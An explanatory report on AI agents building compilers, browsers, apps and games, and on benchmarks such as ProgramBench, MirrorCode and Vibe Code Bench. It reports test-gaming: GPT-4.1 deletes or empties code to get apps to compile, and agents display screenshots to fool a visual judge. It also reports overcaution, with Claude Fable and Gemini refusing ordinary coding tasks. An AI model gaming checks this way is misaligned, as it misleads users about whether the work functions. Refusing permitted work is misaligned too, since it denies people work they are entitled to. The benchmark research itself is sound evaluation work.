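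Carlini asked for an optimising compiler with no outside dependencies, compatible with GCC and able to compile Linux, the operating system kernel. He fixed a few points of the design and left the rest open. The agents had no internet access. Each one ran in an endless loop: when it finished a task, a fresh session started and picked the next. The instructions were to keep going until the compiler was perfect, and the loop gave the agents no way to stop early. (One did manage it, by accidentally shutting down the program that ran its own loop.)

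#### How Carlini kept the agents on track

Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself and spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, because agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. He found existing test suites for C compilers, wrote scripts to build real open-source programs, and designed new tests around the mistakes he saw. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes.

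Some of the work addressed limits specific to language models. Carlini kept the tests' output to a few lines because thousands of lines would fill up the agents' limited memory. Agents also can't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.

At first, the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of separate failing tests, and each agent could take a different one. This stopped working when the agents got to compiling Linux, which is one large job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

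Carlini solved this by using GCC as a compiler known to be correct. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was outside that selection. If it failed, the script recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down which files were causing the failure. This let different agents work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so finding them required a further search for pairs of files.

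A person came up with this clever method, and it works only because GCC already exists. Someone building a kind of program that nobody has built before would have no correct version to substitute for part of it.

#### What the compiler could do

Carlini reports that the compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. It can also compile large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, pass 99% of most compiler test suites, and compile and run the game Doom. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Carlini used the same challenge each time, so this is decent evidence of fast progress, though he may also have improved the harness along the way.

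His list of limits is unusually frank:

- On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code of at most 32 kilobytes. Claude's version came to over 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.
- The assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The demonstration video used GCC's instead.
- Programs it compiles run slower than GCC's, even when GCC does no optimising.
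- New features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits without full success.

#### What outsiders found

Within hours of the release, somebody reported that the compiler couldn't compile "Hello world", usually the first program taught in C courses, even though it was the example in the project's own instructions. On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, the compiler didn't look in the right place for two standard files. Presumably the problem never appeared on the agents' own machines.

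*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a test by an outside engineer, examined the two harder claims. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files in the chosen Linux configuration without errors. The build then failed at the linking stage with about 40,784 errors, because the compiler had generated faulty instructions for joining the files. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, who had used GCC's assembler and linker for his video and warned that Claude's were buggy. But readers who knew only the claim that the compiler "can build Linux" would have expected the build to succeed.

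SQLite compiled with Claude's compiler answered every query correctly and passed all five crash tests. But a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled with GCC and no optimisation took two hours and six minutes with Claude's compiler, 737 times as long.

That figure is a bit misleading because a single query accounts for about 98% of the time. The query looks for rows in one table that are missing from another, and it took 7,432 seconds, compared with 0.047 seconds with GCC. Everything else ran roughly 10 to 15 times slower than with GCC.

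The engineer blames inefficient use of the processor's fast storage, repeated over a billion steps, but this can't fully explain the slow query. If each step is 12 times slower, the whole query should also be only 12 times slower. No processor core could run a billion database steps in the 0.047 seconds GCC's version needed, either. More likely, GCC's version took a shortcut that Claude's version, for some reason, didn't. That would be a bug in the compiled program that leaves the answers correct, so a test that checks only the answers would miss it.

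Chris Lattner, the creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the project's source code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the project a milestone because the agents kept a coherent design across a whole system instead of just writing functions. He compares the compiler to something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He saw nothing new in it, and several choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expects it to do poorly on code unlike its test suite, and says the project's bug reports appear to confirm this.

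The agents had no internet access, but Lattner also believes the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM and effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. Some people found files that closely resemble existing ones. Lattner doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he wrote a C compiler. But the reliance on existing code matters for predicting what agents can build next. Compilers suit them well because decades of public code and textbooks show how to write one.

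### One person, one agent and three days

The blogger who couldn't compile FastRender, embedding-shapes, was annoyed enough to build a rival. Over three days, embedding-shapes directed a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, to build a browser in 20,000 lines of Rust. Willison (2026) reports that it used no outside Rust libraries. It displayed his blog well, including a small icon, though one image was missing, and he found the code pretty readable. The project changed his view that a browser would need a sophisticated system of many agents and millions of lines of code.

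FastRender has about 80 times as much code as the small browser, by Willison's count. It also attempted more, including a JavaScript engine, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the extra agents and million-odd extra lines seem to have helped surprisingly little with showing ordinary pages. The small browser had a skilled person who could look at the result and say what to do next, which FastRender lacked during its runs. Lin would probably answer that the browser was only a test case for studying how to coordinate agents, as he told Willison.

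Two of Cursor's other long runs modified existing software. In one, agents moved the code of Cursor's own editor from one web framework to another, making 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions over more than three weeks. The result passed the company's automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made a product's video rendering 25 times faster. Cursor merged that code, and Lin expected customers to get it soon.

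### What the agents could measure themselves against

| Project | Time | Code | Available checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender | about a week (longest run) | over 1 million lines | web standards, reference screenshots, the Rust compiler |
| C compiler | two weeks | 100,000 lines | test suites, GCC, real programs to compile |
| Cursor's framework change | over three weeks | 266,000 additions, 193,000 deletions | the existing editor and its automatic checks |
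| One-agent browser | three days | 20,000 lines | a person directing the agent |

Before these projects, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he called the existing test suites for browsers "the cheat code". Carlini's experience with the compiler supports his view. The agents did best where Carlini had good tests, such as for translating C correctly, and worse where his tests were weak or missing, such as for speed and installation on a fresh machine. FastRender's agents had detailed standards to read but fewer ways to check whether they had understood them correctly.

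Most software has no correct version to compare it with, as Carlini's compiler had in GCC. Nobody has written a thousand tests of what the customer wants from the to-do list site with accounts, either. A company could write those tests first, but this is skilled work, and it took up most of Carlini's time even though he could draw on decades of other people's tests.

The agents in these projects chose their own steps for days at a time and across thousands of tasks, which no system could do a few years earlier. But when a run went wrong, people worked out why and what to change before the next one. Both large projects date from the start of 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so a repeat today might need less of this help. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, was uneasy about that prospect. He wrote that it is easy to assume the job is done when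 the tests pass, and he worried about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves.

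## Tests that require a whole program and check it with hidden tests

The companies behind the browser and the compiler picked their own projects, and their engineers could study a bad run and start another. During 2026 several research groups published benchmarks that allow neither. The researchers pick the programs, the agent works alone, and hidden tests check whether the result works. These tests give the finished program an input and compare its output with the correct one, so the agent can organise its code in any way.

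Early results looked contradictory. Claude Opus 4.7 completed none of 200 programs on a test called ProgramBench, but had a success rate of 56% on a similar test called MirrorCode.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs from GitHub. For each one, an agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. They include small search tools, the database SQLite, the software that runs the language PHP, and FFmpeg, a large toolkit for converting audio and video.

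One of the programs is jq, which picks values out of structured data files. An agent copying it might read the documentation, then run the original on small files of its own to see what jq prints when the file is empty or the requested value is missing. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager questions. The agent then writes its own version in any programming language, with a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps. It has no internet access, because the stronger models often looked up the original code when they could go online.

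A different agent, which could read the original source code, wrote the hidden tests. It kept adding tests to reach lines of code that no earlier test had run. Each test checks something visible from outside, such as the text the program prints or a file it creates. The team threw out any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran a median of 86% of the lines of code, compared with 64% for the developers' own tests.

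Earlier tests of this kind gave the model more help. Commit0, for example, removes the function bodies from 54 Python libraries, and the model rewrites them within the existing design. John Yang told the data company Snorkel AI that the idea for ProgramBench came from a remark by his co-author Kilian Lieret that the finished product matters more than the implementation.

A program counts as fully resolved only if it passes every test. None of the nine models tested at launch in May 2026 fully resolved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). Two other Claude models also reached 95% on a few programs, and the remaining six models reached it on none. All the models did better on small tools than on FFmpeg or PHP.

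### What an all-or-nothing score measures

Suppose a program has 20 independent features, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. On average 19 of the 20 features will work. But the chance that all of them work is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or only 36%. Here is the same calculation for other success rates:

| Chance that each feature works | Average number working | Chance that all 20 work |
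|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 98% |

Raising the success rate per feature from 90% to 99% fixes fewer than two more features on average, but it raises the all-or-nothing score from 12% to 82%. So this kind of score can stay near zero while models improve a lot, then rise sharply within a few months.

The effect grows with the number of tests. If a program had 770 independent tests and the agent's version had a 99% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all less than once in 2,000 tries. Real tests aren't independent, because one misunderstanding often breaks a group of them at once, so a perfect score is more likely than in this calculation, but still hard to get.

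It's debatable whether a program should count as failing if it fails one test. Yang, Lieret and colleagues argue that a single failure can come from a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. Critics have replied that some tests matter far more than others and that the score should weight them accordingly. Both points seem to me like good reasons not to rely on one number. A copy of a database that passes 99% of its tests might only have a misspelled help message, or it might lose data.

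### How the ProgramBench scores have risen

Less than a week after the original result of zero fully resolved programs, a model resolved one. On May 12, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fully resolved a program at two settings for how much the model reasons, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. The next day, Doroshenko (2026) listed GPT-5.5 in *AI Benchmark Digest* at 0.5% fully resolved (one program) and 13.5% almost resolved (27 programs). Some of the increase may come from the reasoning settings, since the original experiments ran every model at its default.

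AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026), a leaderboard on a site that compares model prices, listed a much higher score of 87.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, but didn't name the metric. The score may be the average share of tests passed, in which case it can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 0.5%. As the table of 20 features shows, a model can get 90% of the features right and still complete only 12% of the programs.

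According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, outside testers found that Claude Fable 5, the first Fable model, refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened 100% of the time on ProgramBench, so a score from those runs shows very little about Fable 5.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode has the same basic idea. Epoch AI built it with METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle complex tasks on their own. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April 2026, and the full version followed in the summer. It has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, tools for biologists, and programs for encryption and compression. Again, the agent can run the original program but can't read its source code, and has no internet access.

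The main difference is that the agent can see some of the tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, and the agent can use the rest as examples. It also has a tool that scores its current version against the visible tests without ending the session. The hidden tests are meant to catch an agent that just stores the right answer to every visible one. A task counts as solved only if the new program prints exactly the same text as the original on every test, visible or hidden.

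Epoch AI runs the scoring in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass by calling it. The researchers also told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded with the current setup.

The best-known result involves gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The researchers believe an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. According to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. MirrorCode requires a program to pass every test, so by its rule no model has solved gotree. The result is still remarkable in practical terms, and it is probably a better argument against all-or-nothing scoring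 than any the critics have made.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 56% across all 25 programs, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. Failed runs usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes a more generous count, in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run above 99%. As with pass@k, the count of 17 includes any program solved at least once, while the 56% is how often the best model succeeded.

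The remaining four programs included ruff, a tool for checking and formatting Python code that gave the models the most trouble. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the largest category. But Clark quotes the researchers as saying that Opus 4.7 "reimplemented" Apple's pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Either pkl isn't in the largest category, or the reimplementation is another near-perfect version that the researchers consider good enough.

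Epoch AI has since changed its leaderboard rules and dropped the small programs, leaving 15 medium and large ones. Agents must write each in two languages, usually Go, which is popular, and Ada, which has much less public code. They get three attempts at each, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens for most programs and had no time limit, and one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

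The new scores therefore aren't comparable to the 56%, because removing the easy programs should lower them and the larger token budget should raise them. Newer models also don't always score higher. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, a forum commenter noted that it ranked below the earlier Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

### Why the same model scored 0% and 56%

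Program size doesn't explain much of the models' failure on ProgramBench. At launch, no model fully resolved even the smallest of the 200 programs. FFmpeg is enormous, but most of the programs are far smaller, and half have fewer than 8,635 lines, about half the size of gotree.

Both tests also use the same scoring rule, which requires a perfect result. But this rule magnifies their other differences, because anything that helps an agent fix its last few errors can turn a zero into a pass.

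The visible tests probably do that. If a MirrorCode agent's program passes 90% of them, the failures show that the program is unfinished and often which cases are wrong. A ProgramBench agent has to create its own checks by running the original program and decide when to stop, so it can easily miss a feature it didn't test.

Budget is the other big difference, although Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that their limits didn't hold the models back. They have some evidence for this. The agent submitted its program voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, while 1.9% ran out of time and one of the 1,800 runs reached the 1,000-step limit.

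That seems right about the limits, but the agents also stopped very early. Opus 4.7 runs cost an average of $3.81 per program, while GPT-5.4 runs cost 33 cents and made only 16 model calls. The gotree run cost about 66 times as much as an average Opus 4.7 run on ProgramBench, though the comparison is imperfect because gotree is larger than most of the 200 programs. More time would not have helped an agent that stopped because it wrongly judged its program complete, but a list of failing tests might have.

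People also disagree about whether the ProgramBench tasks are fair. An agent that could read the source code wrote the hidden tests, and they check behaviour that a user might never discover. As an extreme example, a program could behave normally unless someone types one secret word. An agent that can only run the program would have no reason to try that word, however capable it was.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that the agent has the original program, so it can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the same command. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. But one critic reported that the tests for seqtk, a tool for handling genetic sequences, use two commands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention. Another downloaded the material for FFmpeg and found little more than a note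 that the documentation is online, where the agent can't access it.

If these reports are accurate, the check missed something. Still, a few unfair tasks can't explain why the models failed on all 200, and GPT-5.5's later success shows that at least one is possible. The MirrorCode researchers had only 25 programs and vetted them by hand. One of these researchers suspected that ProgramBench's tasks were unfair, that its setup kept the models from performing at their best, or both. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is meant to fix the benchmark, with 50 redesigned tasks of the same kind and extra controls for fairness, duplicate tests and opportunities to cheat.

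### Zero2Repo: a written specification and no program to copy

An agent in ProgramBench or MirrorCode can always ask the original program what the right answer is. Most customers can't supply a working copy of the software they want. In Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, agents get a written specification instead, which is closer to ordinary work. (The lead authors of ProgramBench and Zero2Repo are different people named Yang.)

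Each of the 17 tasks comes from a real open-source project. The agent receives a requirements document, a list of the exact names and commands that the software must offer, and an empty folder. It has two hours, and it never sees the tests or the original program.

One task is to write a parser for TOML, a common format for settings files. Computers normally store a number like 0.1 as a binary approximation, which can cause small errors in uses such as financial calculations. The specification therefore requires the parser to let users supply their own method for reading decimal numbers. A hidden test supplies an exact method, gives the parser 0.1, and checks that the result is exactly 0.1. It also checks that the parser still reads whole numbers in the normal way. If the parser doesn't, the agent fails the entire task.

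The researchers took some care to make the tasks possible. Before releasing one, they adapted the original project to the new specification and confirmed that it passed every test. They also confirmed that versions with deliberate faults failed. These are some of the October 2026 results, with time and cost for all 17 tasks together:

| Model | Harness | Solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
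| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 4 h 13 min | $80.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 9 h 35 min | $195.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 5 h 18 min | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 10 h 14 min | $178.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 3 h 45 min | $16.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | 4 h 13 min | $3.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | 5 h 5 min | $15.06 |

In the best result, the software passes every hidden test on 15 of 17 projects, at about 15 minutes and $5 per project. The table leaves out Claude Fable because Fable 5.1 sometimes refused to continue on safety grounds while the researchers were building the tasks.

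GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the 17 tasks in the Codex harness than in OpenCode, but the two sets of programs were almost equally good. It passed an average of 99.8% of the tests in Codex and 99.7% in OpenCode, and at least 98% on every task that it failed in OpenCode. The difference in solved tasks came from a few failed tests. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once per task, so another run might well change the order.

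Near misses were also common further down the table. The 18 combinations of model and harness made 306 attempts, of which 134 succeeded. Another 121 reached the hidden tests and failed, but 95 of those attempts passed at least 90% of the tests, and 23 passed at least 99%. One failed only one of 388 tests.

The other 51 attempts never got a complete test result. In 28 of them the agent ran out of time, and in 19 it stopped without submitting anything. These attempts also count as zero, although failing to submit is a very different problem from getting a rule slightly wrong. The strongest agents always submitted something on time, so this problem mostly affects weaker models.

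No agent solved the navigation filter, a program in C that estimates position and movement in three dimensions. The best attempt passed 316 of the 320 tests, and the worst passed fewer than half.

NL2Repo-Bench also starts from written specifications, which people wrote by hand for 104 Python projects. Yang, Shi and colleagues point out that its graders restore the original project's packaging files (the files that let other people install the software) before testing, so an agent can pass even if its own packaging is broken. The ProgramBench researchers object that these specifications already describe how to structure the code, which leaves fewer design decisions to the agent.

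*SWE-AGI* (2026) has agents build programs such as parsers and interpreters from published technical standards. The agents must write in MoonBit, a new programming language with little public code that a model could have memorised.

### Whether the models had seen the programs before

Nearly all of these tests use open-source programs, so the original code was probably in the models' training data. Even without internet access, an agent may have memorized parts of it. The same contamination problem made SWE-bench less reliable, but here a model might have memorized the design of a whole program.

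Epoch AI and METR checked the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it contributed. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because famous programs tend to be large and complicated, so a model could remember a lot of one and still fail to rebuild it.

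Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried to make memorised code less useful by forcing models to write in a different language from the original program. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 dropped noticeably, as expected if they relied partly on memory. But scores for all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, possibly because the rule pushed models towards Python, which they used in 51% of these runs compared with 36% without the rule. The experiment changed both how useful memorised code was and how well the models could write in the language, so it can't separate the two effects.

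Zero2Repo allows another rough check of whether agents do better on software the models have seen before. The researchers chose well-known software that the models had very likely seen for the first 11 projects, and changed the names to make them less recognisable. Adding up the published results for each task shows that agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts (51%) on these projects and 34 of 108 (31%) on the other six. Familiarity may explain some of this gap, but the six could also just be harder. The strongest combination showed hardly any gap, solving 10 of the 11 well-known projects and five of the other six.

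Vetto argues more generally that a model may have seen a program and still be unable to reproduce it. A model that learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked about B. Similarly, a model that has read a tool's source code may not recall it when it sees only the tool's output. This argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, not a measurement. Testing models on unpublished programs would avoid the problem of prior exposure. MirrorCode keeps three of its 25 programs private, and Zero2Repo plans to use new and, where possible, private projects in future versions.

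### The missing human scores

Nobody has published a human score on ProgramBench, so we don't know whether skilled programmers would also score zero, which would change what a model's score of zero means. Getting a human score would be very expensive, since a team might need years to rebuild FFmpeg from its behaviour alone.

John Yang thinks a test can go beyond what people can do. He told Snorkel AI that he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, but that a model might. This is a reasonable defence of setting very hard tasks, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular failure comes from a weak model or an unfair test, which human scores would normally settle. Yang also called the scepticism about ProgramBench helpful and expected his team to get some things wrong.

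For MirrorCode, the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is also the researchers' judgement, and the top of that range is more than eight times the bottom. One engineer who tried some MirrorCode tasks by hand said in a forum discussion that most programs have bugs and an exact copy has to reproduce them, which sometimes meant ruining a clean design to get the same wrong answer as the original. The engineer wrote many automatic checks to find unusual cases, but didn't recall ever reaching 100%.

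## Tests of websites, mobile apps and games

A hidden test can compare a command-line program's printed text with the correct output. Apps, websites and games are harder to score because a screen can look right even when the code behind it doesn't work.

*AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a to-do list app whose "add" button should have opened a second screen. The compiler couldn't find that screen and rejected the code. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the error message, it deleted the instruction that the button was supposed to carry out. The new version compiled and still had the button, but tapping it did nothing, which a screenshot of the list would not reveal.

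### Five ways to score a screen

The simplest method is a script that taps certain buttons and checks what appears. Scripts are consistent, but they have to find the buttons, so Ran and colleagues tell the model the exact internal name of each element their scripts use. Ordinary customers wouldn't do this. Scripts also test only the paths their writers thought of. A big advantage of scripts is that they can check things the screen doesn't show. For example, Google's Android Bench opens the app's database to see whether it saved the data, according to Android Developers.

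In a second method, another AI agent tests the software by following written steps such as "create an account". It can find the button wherever the developer put it, but its judgments can also be wrong. In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), people and four models judged the same 1,401 steps in 18 web apps. Pairs of people agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps they both judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the people on 86% of steps, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

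Comparing screenshots pixel by pixel works badly. According to Android Developers, up to 47.5% of the pixels can differ between two correct screens because of details like the clock, battery icon and text smoothing.

Android Bench instead uses a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge how closely each screen matches a reference picture. In 360 trial runs, the model gave the same score every time it repeated a judgement, though consistent scores can still be wrong. Some agents have tried to fool it by displaying a screenshot of the finished app instead of building the app. To catch this, the benchmark also checks the description of the screen that a phone provides for blind users, which doesn't identify a picture of a button as a button.

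The last method is to show people two results and ask which they prefer. This is probably the best way to judge whether a game is fun, and *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) argues that nobody can judge a game without playing it. But a vote doesn't show why someone preferred one result, and someone who tries an app for five minutes won't find out whether their data is still there next week.

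### Android apps from a description

The Android test that Ran and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has 101 tasks drawn from real open-source apps. For each task, a program explored the original app and recorded what it tapped and what happened. A language model turned the recordings into a description and a set of test scripts, and five experienced Android developers reviewed them.

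The model being tested gets the description, which includes the tests written in plain language, and returns all the app's files at once. The evaluation software compiles them, installs the app on a simulated phone and runs the scripts. It then feeds the app unexpected input to see whether the app crashes.

The table shows the share of the 101 apps that compiled and the share that passed every test, before and after the models got a chance to fix compilation errors:

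| Model | Compiled | Passed | Compiled after fixes | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 15% | 82% | 19% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80% | 12% | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 8% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 1% | 74% | 1% |

To get its apps to compile, GPT-4.1 emptied out the functions that caused errors, which shrank the apps from an average of 367 lines to 58. Of the 75 apps that then compiled, 71 crashed.

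The most common compilation error, at about 40%, was a missing or wrongly named resource, such as an image or a page layout. These mistakes come from failing to keep several files consistent, which a test of single functions like HumanEval would never catch. Many apps also crashed while running. Ran and colleagues write that more than half of the correct apps crashed, but the rates in their table seem to cover every app that compiled. For GPT-5, 24 crashes among 46 compiled apps gives exactly the published 52.17%. If so, the table doesn't show how many of the correct apps crashed.

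These scores are from 2025, and AppForge Bench's *Analyze Results* page lists only the models from the original paper. Android Bench 2.0 is the closest thing to an update, but its tasks are different and mostly larger. GPT-5's apps averaged about 350 lines, while building part of an app in Android Bench 2.0 typically takes 1,200 to 5,500 lines.

Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives results for November 11 on 30 tasks, with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, with a perfect result in 40% of runs, but the margin of error runs from 24% to 56%, so the exact ranking means little. Ten of the tasks involve creating an app or a major part of one, and Sonnet 5.5 passed 23 of its 50 runs on these. On one of them, a book-search app, GPT-6 Astra passed all five runs, Sonnet 5.5 passed one, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none, although Opus completed 95% of the work on average.

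That last result is typical. The leading agents complete over 80% of the work on average but finish far fewer tasks. Android Developers describes the results as looking finished, and the missing pieces are easy to overlook:

- a news widget that never updates when the news changes
- a profile form that loses what the user typed if the phone rotates
- a video that keeps playing after the user scrolls past it

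More time doesn't necessarily help. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol got 84% of the way through converting an app in 94 steps, then spent another 121 steps reaching 86%. It never added the statistics screen or the dark theme.

### Complete web applications

Vibe Code Bench is closer to what people without technical training ask for. Its 100 descriptions are of software such as a habit tracker, a site for reserving parking spaces and a tool for approving company purchases. Half are for validation and half are for the published scores. The agent has up to five hours and can use practice versions of real payment and email services.

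An AI tester then works through each app in a browser. For a social network, one test might be to sign up, write a post, comment on it and sign out. An app's score is the share of its tests that pass, and the benchmark averages this over all the apps.

When Tran and colleagues published their results in March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led with a score of 61.8%, which is not the share of its apps that worked. Among apps by the five best models, only 8.8% passed every test, and 12.8% passed none. The models had particular trouble with outside services. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on apps that needed neither payments nor email but 30% on apps that needed both, though there were only seven of those.

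Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed tests by cause, leaving out apps that didn't start. A feature was missing in 46.7% of the failures, and the user couldn't sign up, log in or get the right kind of account in 20.4%. In another 14.8%, the app blocked something it should have allowed, often because the database's access rules were wrong. Display problems and pages the tester couldn't reach caused only 6%. Most of the login and permission faults wouldn't be visible from a quick look at the home page.

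Scores have risen a lot since. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon at 80.2%. The real improvement is probably larger than the rise from 61.8%, because Vals AI made the grading stricter in November. A test used to pass if 90% of its steps worked, and now every step has to. A second model also reviews each failure, so that the tester's mistakes don't count against the app.

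Vals AI regraded existing apps under the new rules without asking the models to rebuild them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gave that model 90.35% in June, and the same apps now score 75.30%. The drop comes from the new rules and doesn't mean the model got worse.

The cost of building an app has fallen even faster. Meta's Muse Ember scores 64.0% under the stricter rules at about five cents an app, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8% at $11.91 an app.

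Tran and colleagues note that they didn't measure security, visual design or code quality. An app that let strangers read each other's to-do lists could get a perfect score if no test checked for it.

### Small changes to a Rails application

Claude Fable 5.1 scored even higher, 92%, but on a very different kind of test. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gave models 21 small tasks in Writebook, an existing application built with Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications. Each model attempted each task three times, and hidden checks tested the results. Fable 5.1 passed 58 of its 63 runs, the same as Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 failed one task all three times and passed 58 of the 60 runs on the others.

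The median run took 5.4 minutes, and all 63 runs together cost $75. The tasks include repairing a faulty redirect and fixing the problems listed in a security report. Some models failed these tasks because they refused to attempt them. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that the wording of the redirect task was enough to make Gemini 3.7 Flash refuse it.

The agents only had to change a small part of a working application, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well they can build a site from one sentence. Fable 5.1 itself scores 78.7% on Vibe Code Bench and passes 22.7% of runs on Android Bench. The scoring rules also differ, so these three numbers don't precisely measure the difficulty of the tasks, but anyone quoting the 92% should say what the tasks were.

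Code that passes the checks may also differ from what a Rails programmer would write. Each task has a built-in Rails function that suits it, and Fable 5.1 used that function without being told to in 41% of runs, the best result so far. A model can instead write its own version that passes the same checks, but other programmers then have to maintain it.

### Games that work and games that people like

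*GameCraft-Bench* (2026) tested agents on building 140 games in a real game engine. GPT-5.5 scored 39.5% overall, just behind the leader. It scored 54% for core mechanics and 39% for depth of content. Agents could often program basic actions such as jumping and shooting, but had more trouble building a complete game around them.

In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked people which agent-built games they preferred. The 108 tasks are based on popular commercial games, usually cut down to one part, such as a boss fight or a race. The agent gets a description of 2,500 to 5,100 words and some reference images, and has to find or make its own 3D models. A typical build takes hours and around a thousand tool calls.

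The researchers scored each game in three ways. Automatic tests checked the rules in the game's code, for example whether a critical hit does the right damage. An agent played the game and recorded short clips, which a model judged for 3D presentation and playability. Finally, people played two games built from the same description, without knowing which agents had made them, and voted.

To turn votes into scores, Bai and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength. If two agents have strengths a and b, the chance that the first one wins is

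P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The vote score in this table is the agent's expected win rate against an average opponent:

| Model | Function | 3D presentation | Playability | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
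| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Astra and Kimi K3 are tied on function, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. Appearance probably explains some of this preference, since Kimi K3 is 16 points behind Astra on presentation. But it can't explain all of it, because GLM-5.3 did slightly better than Kimi K3 in the votes, even though its games look far worse and it is behind on all three automatic scores. Bai and colleagues point out that the judge saw short silent clips, while the voters played a whole session.

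The clips may also show scenes that the testing agent couldn't reach by playing, because it can change the game's internal state to jump to them. A clear victory screen can therefore earn a good score even if nobody can win the game.

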